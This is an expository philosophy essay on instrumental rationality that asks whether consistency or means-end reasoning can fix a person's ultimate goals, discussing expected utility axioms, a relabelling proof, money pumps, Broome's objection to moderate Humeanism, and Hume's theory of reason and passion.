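# Instrumental Rationality and the Choice of Ultimate Goals

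## What instrumental rationality is and what it would mean for it to fix ends

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality (rationality in action and decision, as opposed to belief) that concerns means and ends. A person is instrumentally rational when she takes suitable means to her ends, given what she believes. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing.

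Almost everyone agrees that practical rationality includes this much, but they disagree about whether it includes anything more. Instrumentalists think it doesn't, so nobody can criticise a person's ultimate goals as irrational in themselves. If they are right, a person whose goals morality serves badly makes no rational mistake when she ignores it.

### Means, ends and where the questions stop

In ordinary speech a means is often a tool, but philosophers usually use the word for an action, a choice or an intention, which can bring about an end in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several: flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that would interrupt the school year. Many means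 only make success more likely.

An end is whatever a person aims at. She pursues an instrumental end for the sake of something else, and a final end, or ultimate goal, for its own sake. The same thing can be both, as when someone pursues health for its own sake and also because she needs it for work.

Repeatedly asking "why?" will usually show whether someone wants a thing as a means or for its own sake. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness hurts. Asked why he minds pain, the man can give no further reason, because he doesn't avoid pain in order to get something else. He might also say that he wants health so that he can work, work so that he can earn money, and money because it buys pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure.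 Hume thought every such chain must end, because it cannot go on forever, and "something must be desirable on its own account" if anything is to be desirable as a means.

The game gives a good reason to think that each person's answers stop somewhere, but not that everyone's answers stop in the same place. It also leaves open whether a critic could find fault with where someone stops. Hume's further claim, that ultimate ends do not depend on the intellect at all, needs its own argument.

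### The means-end requirement

What does an instrumentally irrational person get wrong? Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and yet does not intend to get on her bike. Each of these attitudes is harmless alone. The trouble is in having the whole combination. Stated generally, an agent violates the means-end requirement when

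- she intends an end E,
- she believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, and
- she does not intend M.

The wording is careful because looser versions would count rational people as irrational. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there can rationally refuse to fly if she means to go by sea, so the belief has to concern a necessary means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth needs to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, even if she believes it is unavoidable, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that timing matters too, since a new doctoral student who intends to get the degree need not form an intention today about paperwork that is years away.

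The requirement also concerns intentions, which are more demanding than wishes. Way imagines a person who wants both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film at its last showing. She will have to leave one of these desires unsatisfied, which is not irrational, but it would be irrational for her to *intend* to do both.

The grocery shopper can remove the clash by forming the intention to get on her bike, by giving up on the groceries, or by coming to believe that a neighbour will drive her. Philosophers disagree about whether all three are equally good and about what reason anyone has to avoid the clash. The requirement doesn't oblige her to keep the end she started with, and it never obliged her to adopt it, which is what matters for the choice of ends. It applies to any E and any M. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip observe, two people who disagree completely about whether an end is worth pursuing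 can still agree that it is irrational to intend that end without intending what one believes to be the means to it.

### Being coherent and having good reason

Suppose a madman wants to start a nuclear war more than he wants anything else. He intends to start one, and he knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it. His attitudes fit together if he also intends to press the button, but not if he keeps his plan without forming that intention. So as long as he keeps the plan, coherence by itself counts in favour of intending to press the button.

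The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the case appears, sets out two kinds of answer to whether the madman has good reason to press the button. On a desire-based theory, also called the Humean theory of reasons, what an agent has reason to do depends on what she desires, so the madman ought to intend to press it. On a value-based theory, what an agent has reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing, regardless of what she wants, so he presumably ought not to. Supporters of both theories can accept that he is coherent, but they disagree about what he has reason to do.

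Kiesewetter and Worsnip use "structural rationality" for coherence among attitudes and "substantive rationality" for responding properly to reasons. Some philosophers would keep the word "rational" for coherence alone. The choice of label matters little, but it is very important not to slip from one idea to the other, which is easy to do in either direction.

The question about ends becomes too easy if "rational" shifts to mean "responsive to reasons". If a nuclear war gives everyone a reason to prevent it, then the madman's goal is irrational. But that conclusion depends on a substantive value, a claim about what is worth pursuing that follows neither from consistency nor from reasoning about means. The harder question is whether anyone can condemn his goal without relying on such a value.

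The other slide is to treat coherence as a source of reasons. Suppose a student intends to pass a class and believes that she can pass only by cheating on the exam. If it followed that she ought to cheat, people could create reasons to do almost anything just by intending something that required it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Way notes that many of them find it very implausible. The student could also become coherent by giving up her intention to pass.

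### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Real agents, unlike those discussed so far, have many competing ends and are usually unsure what will achieve them. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) gives the example of a desire for leisure, which may have to give way to professional success if success matters more to the person. Decision theory tries to treat such trade-offs exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes its standard version, expected utility theory, as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

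The theory starts from preferences. To prefer Cardiff to Bangkok is to judge Cardiff more desirable or choiceworthy. Most philosophers use the word this way, though some economists mean only that the person would choose Cardiff. A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities.

Lotteries make it possible to measure how strong a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a traveller who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Her ranking leaves it unclear whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff in her eyes or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff or else Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam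 a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Then

utility of Bangkok = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the lottery, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the traveller maximises expected utility, she will choose Bangkok over a fifty-fifty lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth only 1/2. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the numbers carry the same information as before, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can give the same temperature.

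Why should anyone's preferences behave so neatly? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit some utility function in this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
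- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery over A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still likes it at least as much when each comes mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left her with what she started with and less money. Continuity sounds wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

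The best-known counterexample is to the independence axiom, and the French economist Maurice Allais introduced it in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates the axiom. People with these preferences often do not seem irrational.

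Utility in this theory represents a person's preferences, which need not be for pleasure, money or her own interests. A saint's preferences can satisfy the axioms, and her utility function will then give high numbers to other people's welfare. A utility function does not justify the preferences it represents. The traveller's 3/4, for example, records what she already preferred, so citing it as a reason to prefer Bangkok would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. The argument that consistent choice leaves final ends open starts from the fact that none of the four axioms mentions a particular outcome.

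### Three things that "fixing ends" could mean

A philosopher who claims that rationality fixes ends may mean that it *selects* a single set of final ends, which every rational agent would have. An example is the thesis that a rational agent must aim only at her own pleasure. Claims of this kind are extremely strong. If rationality requires only coherence, two coherent agents with different final ends are enough to refute any such claim.

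She may mean only that rationality excludes some sets of ends and leaves the rest alone. The axioms already do this in a thin sense, since they rule out circular preferences. But circular preferences are defective in their pattern, and a person can fix that without ceasing to care about any of the things she was ranking. Excluding an end because of its content requires more. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a popular proposal on which theorists "launder" desires before counting them, throwing out any that depend on a false belief or would not survive calm and well-informed reflection. They say that a theorist who also throws out substantively objectionable desires has abandoned the Humean framework, because she is relying on a standard that does not come from the agent's own dispositions. If the madman is calm and has his facts right, only this last kind of laundering is sure to exclude his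 ends.

Or she may mean that rationality *requires* certain ends, which every agent must have in addition to whatever else they want. Kantian constructivists argue that some principles bind us because we commit ourselves to them whenever we will anything at all. If an end such as respect for other agents followed from such a commitment, the madman would have to adopt it and give up his plan for the war.

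These claims need different arguments, and different objections would refute them. A requirement to have a particular end excludes every set of ends that lacks it, but an exclusion may not require any particular end. For example, a ban on wanting nuclear war does not specify what to want instead. Showing that many different sets of ends are rationally permissible would refute the claim that rationality selects a single set, but all the permissible sets could still have something in common.

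### Ends and moral rules

Whether rationality fixes final ends is a separate question from whether it fixes moral rules for agents who already have their ends, and a person can answer no to the first and yes to the second. Suppose one neighbour wants above all to be rich and another wants time to pray, and that neither reasoned her way to her goal or has any reason to give it up. Both may still do better if people leave each other's property alone, in which case each has an instrumental argument for a rule against theft, at least while others keep to it. How far such arguments extend is uncertain. Way says that if instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, then being moral is rational only when it is a good means to one's ends, and that it seems easy to imagine cases in which it is not. A person can also answer yes to the first question and no to the second, since rationality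 might require every agent to care about her own future, for example, without committing her to any moral rule.

Hobbesian contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes in justifying moral rules as agreements that serve each party's existing interests, answer no to the question about ends because they take those interests as given. Beyond those interests, they think moral rules need only circumstances in which agreement benefits each party. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, also answers no, since he assumes rational beings with ends of their own. But he thinks principles of justice also need fair conditions of choice, which he supplies with a "veil of ignorance" that hides from each party her talents, her place in society and even her conception of the good.

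## The argument that consistent choice leaves final ends open

An agent is consistent, in the sense that matters here, if her preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory. One might hope that a strict enough demand for consistency would leave her with only one possible set of final ends. A short argument shows that it would not:

1. Rationality requires nothing of an agent's final ends except that her preferences satisfy the axioms.
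2. If a preference order satisfies the axioms, so does every order that results from relabelling the outcomes, which means letting them trade places in the ranking.
3. So if only one order satisfied the axioms, relabelling would never change it.
4. The only order that relabelling never changes is total indifference.
5. Some orders other than total indifference satisfy the axioms.

The axioms therefore do not single out any order, so rationality does not single out any final ends. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1, which is a philosophical claim. Premises 2 to 5 are matters of proof.

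### Relabelling the outcomes

Suppose a town has one empty plot and enough money to build a garden, a hospital or a monument on it. Two councillors, Ada and Bruno, have these utilities:

| | Garden | Hospital | Monument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bruno | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A colleague suggests tossing a coin to choose between the garden and the monument. The toss is worth (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 0.5 to Ada and (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1) = 0.5 to Bruno, so both prefer the hospital, which each values at 0.6. Neither has violated an axiom, even though Ada likes the garden best and the monument least and Bruno has the opposite ranking.

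Bruno's preferences are Ada's with the garden and the monument exchanged. Whenever Ada would accept a gamble, Bruno would accept the same gamble with those two outcomes exchanged. If his preferences contained a cycle, hers would contain a corresponding one.

The general proof works in the same way. Let π be a relabelling, which assigns to each outcome x an outcome π(x), with no two outcomes sent to the same place. To relabel a lottery L, give π(x) whatever probability L gave to x, and call the result πL. Now define a new order by the rule that

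πL is at least as good as πM in the new order exactly when L is at least as good as M in the old one.

The new order is complete and transitive because it copies the old one comparison by comparison. The other two axioms, continuity and independence, concern mixtures of lotteries. They carry over because relabelling a mixture gives the same result as mixing the relabelled lotteries:

π(pL + (1 − p)M) = pπL + (1 − p)πM.

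This establishes premise 2, and premise 3 follows from it. If only one order satisfied the axioms, every relabelled version of it would also satisfy them and so would have to be the same order.

For premise 4, suppose that no relabelling changes a certain order, but that the order ranks some outcome x above another outcome y. Exchanging only x and y gives an order that ranks y above x, which contradicts the assumption that relabelling changes nothing. An order that no relabelling changes must therefore treat all outcomes as equally good, and then all lotteries over them have the same expected utility. Ada's order is enough to establish premise 5. An agent who was totally indifferent would have no ends to pursue anyway.

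The proof also shows that the axioms permit every strict preference between two outcomes, including the madman's preference for nuclear war over peace, and require none. This is stronger than the proof's stated conclusion, since rationality could exclude or require some ends without selecting a complete set. Given any two outcomes, we can start from any consistent order that contains a strict preference and relabel it so that the preferred outcome becomes the first of the two and the other becomes the second. The relabeled order is also consistent, so the axioms permit preferring the first outcome to the second, however strange that preference would be.

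The axioms do not even require Ada and Bruno to agree about the hospital. If the hospital and the monument swapped places in Ada's row, she would still be consistent, but she would rank the hospital last. She and Bruno agree because of the ends they happen to have and the options in front of them. Such agreement may matter a great deal for moral rules, but it does not change either councillor's final ends.

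### How much the premises assume

The proof treats outcomes as separate items that can be swapped freely. This would fail if the list included both "a garden" and "a garden with a pond", since a person can't have the second without the first. The usual remedy is to describe each outcome so fully that no two can occur together and nothing the agent cares about is missing. The argument is most open to attack at this step.

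Premise 1 is close to Fehige's definition of instrumentalism in *Instrumentalism* (2001). Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, say that people usually take the theory of rational choice to treat reason as an instrument for achieving one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". Someone who thinks that rationality also demands, say, concern for one's own future health will reject the premise, and the proof gives them no reason to reconsider.

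The proof does show, however, that he needs a principle that treats health differently from other outcomes because of what health is. Such a principle expresses a substantive value, and he will have to defend it by some means other than consistency. Adding more formal axioms will not help him, because any axiom that mentions no particular outcome will still hold when the outcomes are relabelled, just as the original four do. Dropping an axiom will not help either. People with Allais's preferences violate independence, but a theory that dropped independence to allow for those preferences would leave ends at least as open as before.

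### The regress of reasons

A second version of the argument concerns reasons instead of preferences. Reasons seem to pass from ends to means, so that a reason to attend a conference gives someone a reason to register for it. The exact principle is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who has a reason to relieve his hunger. Eating a sandwich would relieve it, and so would killing himself, but many people will deny that he has any reason at all to kill himself.

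On every version of the principle, though, there must be a reason for the end before any reason can pass to the means. Rules of inheritance determine who gets a fortune next, but they don't explain how the family first became rich. Similarly, if the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, nobody would have a reason to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Nozick, among others, for the conclusion that there would have to be a kind of rationality other than the instrumental kind.

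Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that a follower of Hume might be tempted to accept together:

- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot convey reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- No end is rational or irrational in itself.

If all three claims are true, practical reason supports nothing. Anyone who believes that people have reasons for action must therefore reject at least one. Someone who believes in objective value can reject the third and say that some ends are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, uses the regress to argue that even Humeans rely on a requirement that is not instrumental.

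Hubin is a Humean, and he gives up the second claim. He draws on a dispute in the philosophy of law. A statute is valid if lawmakers enacted it in accordance with a more basic law, and that law may be valid because of one more basic still, but the chain has to end somewhere. Hans Kelsen held that we presuppose the validity of the most basic rule. H. L. A. Hart thought this was confused. In his view, the basic rule supplies the test of validity for all the others, so it is neither valid nor invalid itself, and people simply accept it. He compared the claim that we assume its validity to the claim that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length.

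For Hubin, final ends work like Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about a person's psychology, and an action's being rationally advisable for her consists in its being suitably related to them. The ends themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable, and it is a mistake to think they have to be.

It is not obvious that a brute fact about someone can give her reasons. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, and could not see how this gave the man even a slight reason to turn them on. Hubin agrees that it does not, but replies that having a disposition is not the same as valuing something. A person who reliably falls asleep in department meetings does not thereby value sleeping in them. This answers Quinn's example, but his defenders can still ask what must be added to a disposition before it gives anyone a reason, and Hubin does not offer a full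 account.

Hubin openly accepts the larger drawback of his view. He holds that when we say someone has a reason to act, we mean only that the action would promote her ends, and we aren't recommending it. He says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. So his theory doesn't settle what people should do, as opposed to what would promote their ends, and his critics may feel that this was the question they were asking.

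That dispute can stay open here, because on either view means-end reasoning does not determine which final ends to have. The critics hold that final ends need a justification that means-end reasoning cannot supply, while Hubin holds that they need no justification.

### What consistency forbids

The axioms permit every preference between two outcomes, but they do not permit every combination. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Suppose he owns the Fiat shares, and a schemer called Don offers him a series of swaps for a small fee, say a dollar each time:

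- Herb pays a dollar to swap Fiat for Volkswagen, which he prefers.
- He pays a dollar to swap Volkswagen for Renault, which he prefers.
- He pays a dollar to swap Renault for Fiat, which he prefers.

Herb now has the shares he started with but three dollars less. Don can repeat the trades, and he never needs to know anything Herb doesn't. Philosophers call this a money pump. It relies only on what Herb already cares about, and Don could charge the fee in anything else Herb values.

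It also doesn't constrain Herb's ends. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. Reversing his preference between Fiat and Volkswagen gives the ranking Fiat, Renault, Volkswagen. Reversing the one between Fiat and Renault gives Renault, Volkswagen, Fiat, and reversing the one between Renault and Volkswagen gives Volkswagen, Fiat, Renault. Each company comes first in one of these rankings, and Don can't money-pump Herb if he has any of them. If one ranking is better for Herb than the others, that is because he wants a high return and one company will provide it.

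The argument assumes that Herb is willing to pay for each improvement and trades up whenever he can. Filipović points out that if Herb were content with any acceptable shares, he could keep his cyclic preferences and send Don away. Filipović also cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violate the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money. I wouldn't put much weight on this as a defence of Herb, since preferences that leave him open to exploitation are still flawed even if nobody exploits them. But it does suggest that protection from people like Don is a weak practical reason to be consistent.

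Some philosophers apply the demand to the whole course of an agent's choices. Chrisoula Andreou, whose view Thoma (2024) discusses, holds that an agent's choices over time should not leave her with an outcome from a lower category of appraisal than one she could have reached. Roughly, she should not end up with something she regards as bad when she could have had something she regards as good. This requirement also takes the agent's own appraisals as given.

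A more basic problem is that nobody can identify a money pump just by watching someone trade. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter any room. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then moves to the sauna, the swimming pool, and back to the Jacuzzi, paying each time. He is back where he was, three dollars poorer, but nobody thinks he has been foolish, because he wanted a turn in each room. If Herb enjoyed owning each company's shares for a while, his trades would make just as much sense. To call him irrational, we have to know what he wants, and in particular whether he regards the Fiat shares he ends with as the same outcome as the Fiat shares he began with.

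### Broome's objection

John Broome used this dependence on description to object to moderate Humeanism. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean also believes that some patterns of preference, such as cycles, are irrational. Premise 1 of the relabelling argument is a moderate Humean claim, and Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

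His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice can explain them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him. But turning down a mountaineering trip to stay at home would be cowardly, whereas turning it down to visit Rome would only show that he was cultured.

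It seems harsh to call Maurice irrational, and there is an easy way to avoid it. Say that he faces four outcomes instead of three, because staying at home when the alternative is Rome differs from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences then run, from best to worst:

home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering).

There is no longer a cycle. But if Maurice can redescribe outcomes this way, so can everyone else. Any agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can remove the cycle by splitting A into "A when the alternative is B", ranked at the top, and "A when the alternative is C", ranked at the bottom. Even Herb can claim to be consistent by saying that Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen are different outcomes. If people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity doesn't rule out anything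 they might do.

Banning fine descriptions altogether would not help, because ordinary preferences need them. *Rational Powers in Action II* points out that someone who prefers fresh apples to pears might still choose a succulent pear over a fresh apple that is dry and low-quality. So we need a way to tell which differences count.

Broome considers two rules. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows the distinction but requires people to be indifferent between the two outcomes when there is no such difference. Under either rule, Herb's preferences would count as irrational, provided that the mere presence of another company's shares is no reason to like Fiat more or less. Maurice's might count as rational, if staying at home really would be cowardly. But both rules assume that certain preferences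 are irrational on their own, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

The judgements he needs are hard to make. In a variant that Filipović discusses, Maurice expects that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, in a way that justifies a preference, without first deciding whether Maurice is rational to care about it. The rule was meant to settle that question. This is a serious difficulty for anyone applying Broome's rules, but it doesn't help the Humean, who still has to explain what transitivity forbids.

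If Broome is right, premise 1 is false, because rationality includes more than the axioms, and the relabelling proof does not apply to the additional requirements. A rule that requires indifference between Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen is about particular outcomes. If we swap one of these two Fiat outcomes with Renault and leave the other in place, a permitted ranking can become a forbidden one.

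As they stand, such rules settle little about final ends. They require people to ignore differences that don't matter. A garden and a monument differ in many ways that could justify a preference, so Ada and Bruno both comply even though they rank the two oppositely. To show that one of them is wrong, Broome would need a further claim about whether the garden or the monument is better. But if his objection succeeds, the instrumentalist can no longer dismiss such claims simply by saying that no single preference can be judged irrational.

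### Humean replies

James Dreier replies that transitivity still forbids some preferences even when outcomes are very finely described. Maurice now prefers home-instead-of-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity he must also prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is on offer is no longer home-instead-of-Rome. But he can imagine it, by asking himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if no cowardice were involved. If the answer is no, or if he never cared about cowardice and just hadn't noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational after all.

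Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, offers a counterexample to Dreier's test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice but a different reason for it. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. We have no reason to think she would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to the mountains, so she fails the test although she seems reasonable.

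This case looks less damaging than Mamou thinks. Rome is the outcome to split, because her feelings there depend on the alternative. The test is then whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and presumably she does. Mamou anticipates this reply and objects that agents would have to check many imaginary preferences before claiming to be rational. That may be so, but the test would still rule out some preferences.

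Filipović's objection is harder to answer. Herb can acquire the imaginary preferences too. If he says that he would prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, he meets the requirement, though his actual choices look as circular as before. Dreier's reply therefore preserves transitivity as a constraint on people's mental states, but no pattern of choices between pairs of options is enough to violate it. Broome had already made this point in a passage that Mamou quotes, where he says that even a moderate Humean has to allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", meaning preferences between options that a person could actually choose between.

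Mamou's own defence is that the problem lies outside decision theory. A textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball assumes that the gambler cares about the money and not about the colour for its own sake. Decision theorists generally assume that their starting description contains everything that matters to the agent, and only then ask whether she is consistent. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome descriptions are complete in this sense. Once he has settled on one, transitivity applies to it. Mamou concludes that moderate Humeanism neither allows nor forbids rules about description, and he would like a separate theory to supply them.

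I think this only moves the difficulty to the question of which description is right, and Mamou grants that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at that earlier stage. Filipović poses a dilemma. If the agent's own concerns determine what belongs in the description, then Herb has his four outcomes, because he cares very much which shares are offered together. If something else determines it, then rationality requires more than consistency.

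A Humean can reasonably take the first option. She can say that two outcomes differ for an agent if, and only if, the agent cares about the difference for its own sake. Whether Herb cares is a fact about him, and we can settle it without judging whether he ought to. If a high return really is his only objective, then the pairing of the shares makes no difference to him, and his cyclic preferences are inconsistent by his own standards. If he cares for its own sake about owning Fiat shares rather than Renault shares, but not about owning Fiat shares rather than Volkswagen shares, he is consistent, though very odd. On this view, consistency forbids less than we might have thought, and we have to know a lot about a person before we can accuse her of violating it. But it still forbids some combinations of preferences, and the agent's ends determine which differences matter.

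The drawback is that money pumps no longer show what they seemed to show. Even with his four outcomes ranked in order, Maurice will pay to swap mountaineering for Rome and pay again to swap Rome for home. If he is then offered mountaineering, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with mountaineering again. Broome thought this unfair to Maurice and compared it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader uses no trick or special knowledge, and that a money pump works on goods people can exchange, however they describe them. He would describe outcomes coarsely, as exchangeable goods, and give up the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every situation. Ada and Bruno may keep their different ends on that proposal too, because a weaker consistency requirement cannot rule out more ends.

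### Whether causal facts make a difference

Another objection to the argument is that relabelling treats all outcomes alike, even though they have different effects in the world. Hospitals save lives, for example, and people have to be alive to do almost anything else. Facts like these might show that some final ends are more rational than others.

Facts of this kind affect what it is rational to do. Suppose the councillors can either accept the hospital or hold a referendum, which both expect to produce the garden with probability 0.8 and the monument with probability 0.2. The referendum is worth 0.8 to Ada, so she should hold it. It is worth 0.2 to Bruno, so he should accept the hospital. If a new poll reverses the odds, Ada should accept the hospital and Bruno should hold the referendum. The facts determine which lottery each action amounts to, but how good that lottery is for each councillor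 depends on their utilities, which the poll has not changed.

The usefulness of a hospital likewise depends on an agent's ends. An agent who learns that the hospital will save lives has a reason to think better of it if she cares about those lives, or about something the survivors will do. Many agents with very different final ends will therefore have reason to want a hospital as a means. But learning that it will save lives won't change the mind of someone who cares only about having a monument on that plot.

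In Hubin's example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She tries to keep the peace because she thinks harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing. It never will, and the relationship will improve only if Amelia stands up for herself. Because she wants the healthy relationship, these facts mean that she should stop pursuing harmony, which was only ever a means to it.

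Hubin then supposes that Amelia cannot have a healthy relationship, and that as long as she wants it she will keep wasting time and effort she needs for her other ends. This gives her a reason to try to stop wanting it, although it is one of her final ends. Here causal facts count against a final end, but only because she cares about other things.

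## Hume and the Humean theories of motivation and of reasons

When Amelia has reason to give up one of her final ends, that reason comes from other things she wants. Many philosophers think reasoning can never do more than this, and they usually trace the idea to Hume. But at least three views are called Humean. Hume's own view was that passions can be neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The Humean theory of motivation is that belief alone never moves anyone to act, so every motivated action needs a desire. The Humean theory of reasons is that what a person has reason to do depends on what she desires. People often take an argument for one of these views as support for the others, but one can be true without the others, and they have different implications for how far reason can set ends.

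### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the old idea that virtue consists in reason overcoming passion. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he begins by arguing that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He recognises two kinds of reasoning: demonstration, as in arithmetic, and reasoning from experience about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another will not move someone who cares about neither.

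Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, and anything that could supply one could also move a person by itself, which he thinks reason cannot do. He therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his view, apparent struggles between reason and passion are struggles between passions, including calm ones. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children cause little disturbance in the mind, so people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

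Hume then gives a separate argument about truth. An idea copies something, so it can match or fail to match what it copies, but a passion copies nothing. He says that when he is angry, his anger refers to no other object, any more than his thirst or his height does. He repeats the argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* and adds that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. Only something that represents can be false, and passions represent nothing, so no passion can be contrary to reason.

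The claim that passions represent nothing looks wrong, because people are angry *at* someone, *about* something. Schmidt, in *Hume and the Unity of Reasons*, notes that Hume elsewhere gives passions objects. Benevolence, for example, has another person as its object and her interest as its end. Hume could retreat to the weaker claim that wanting something does not represent it as being the case. Wanting a friend to prosper, for instance, is not false if she fails. But an opponent might answer that to want something is to see it as good, and that a person can be wrong about that. Hume would then need a further argument that goodness is not something we can get right or wrong.

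Hume allows that people call passions unreasonable in two situations. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that does not exist, or choose means that will not work. Suppose a man sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and then picks a bad way of reaching it. He has made two mistakes, both about matters of fact, and Hume insists that no third mistake is possible. Once the man learns how the fruit tastes, he will stop wanting it.

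Hume's notorious examples follow from this. According to Hume, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Neither does a man who would accept total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. People quote the second case less often, but it shows that Hume is not recommending selfishness. He can still condemn the first man, though not as unreasonable, because he holds that actions "may be laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable".

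This goes further than the relabelling argument, which left each individual preference open but still allowed some combinations to be ruled out as inconsistent, such as Herb's cycle of car shares. A cycle of preferences need not contain any false judgement, so if Hume is right about what reason is, even a cycle need not be contrary to reason.

Hume adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good" to the greater. How surprising this is depends on what "good" means. If it means enjoyment, a person can knowingly choose the lesser good and still satisfy all four axioms, since her utility function need not measure pleasure. Hume suggests this reading when he explains that a trivial good can sometimes arouse more desire than the greatest enjoyment, as a well-placed one-pound weight can raise a hundred. But if a person's greater good is whatever best satisfies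 her strongest desires, a desire-based theorist has to call the preference unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the man who chooses his own ruin. If ruin runs counter to what he most wants, his choice is unreasonable on the desire-based theory but not on Hume's view.

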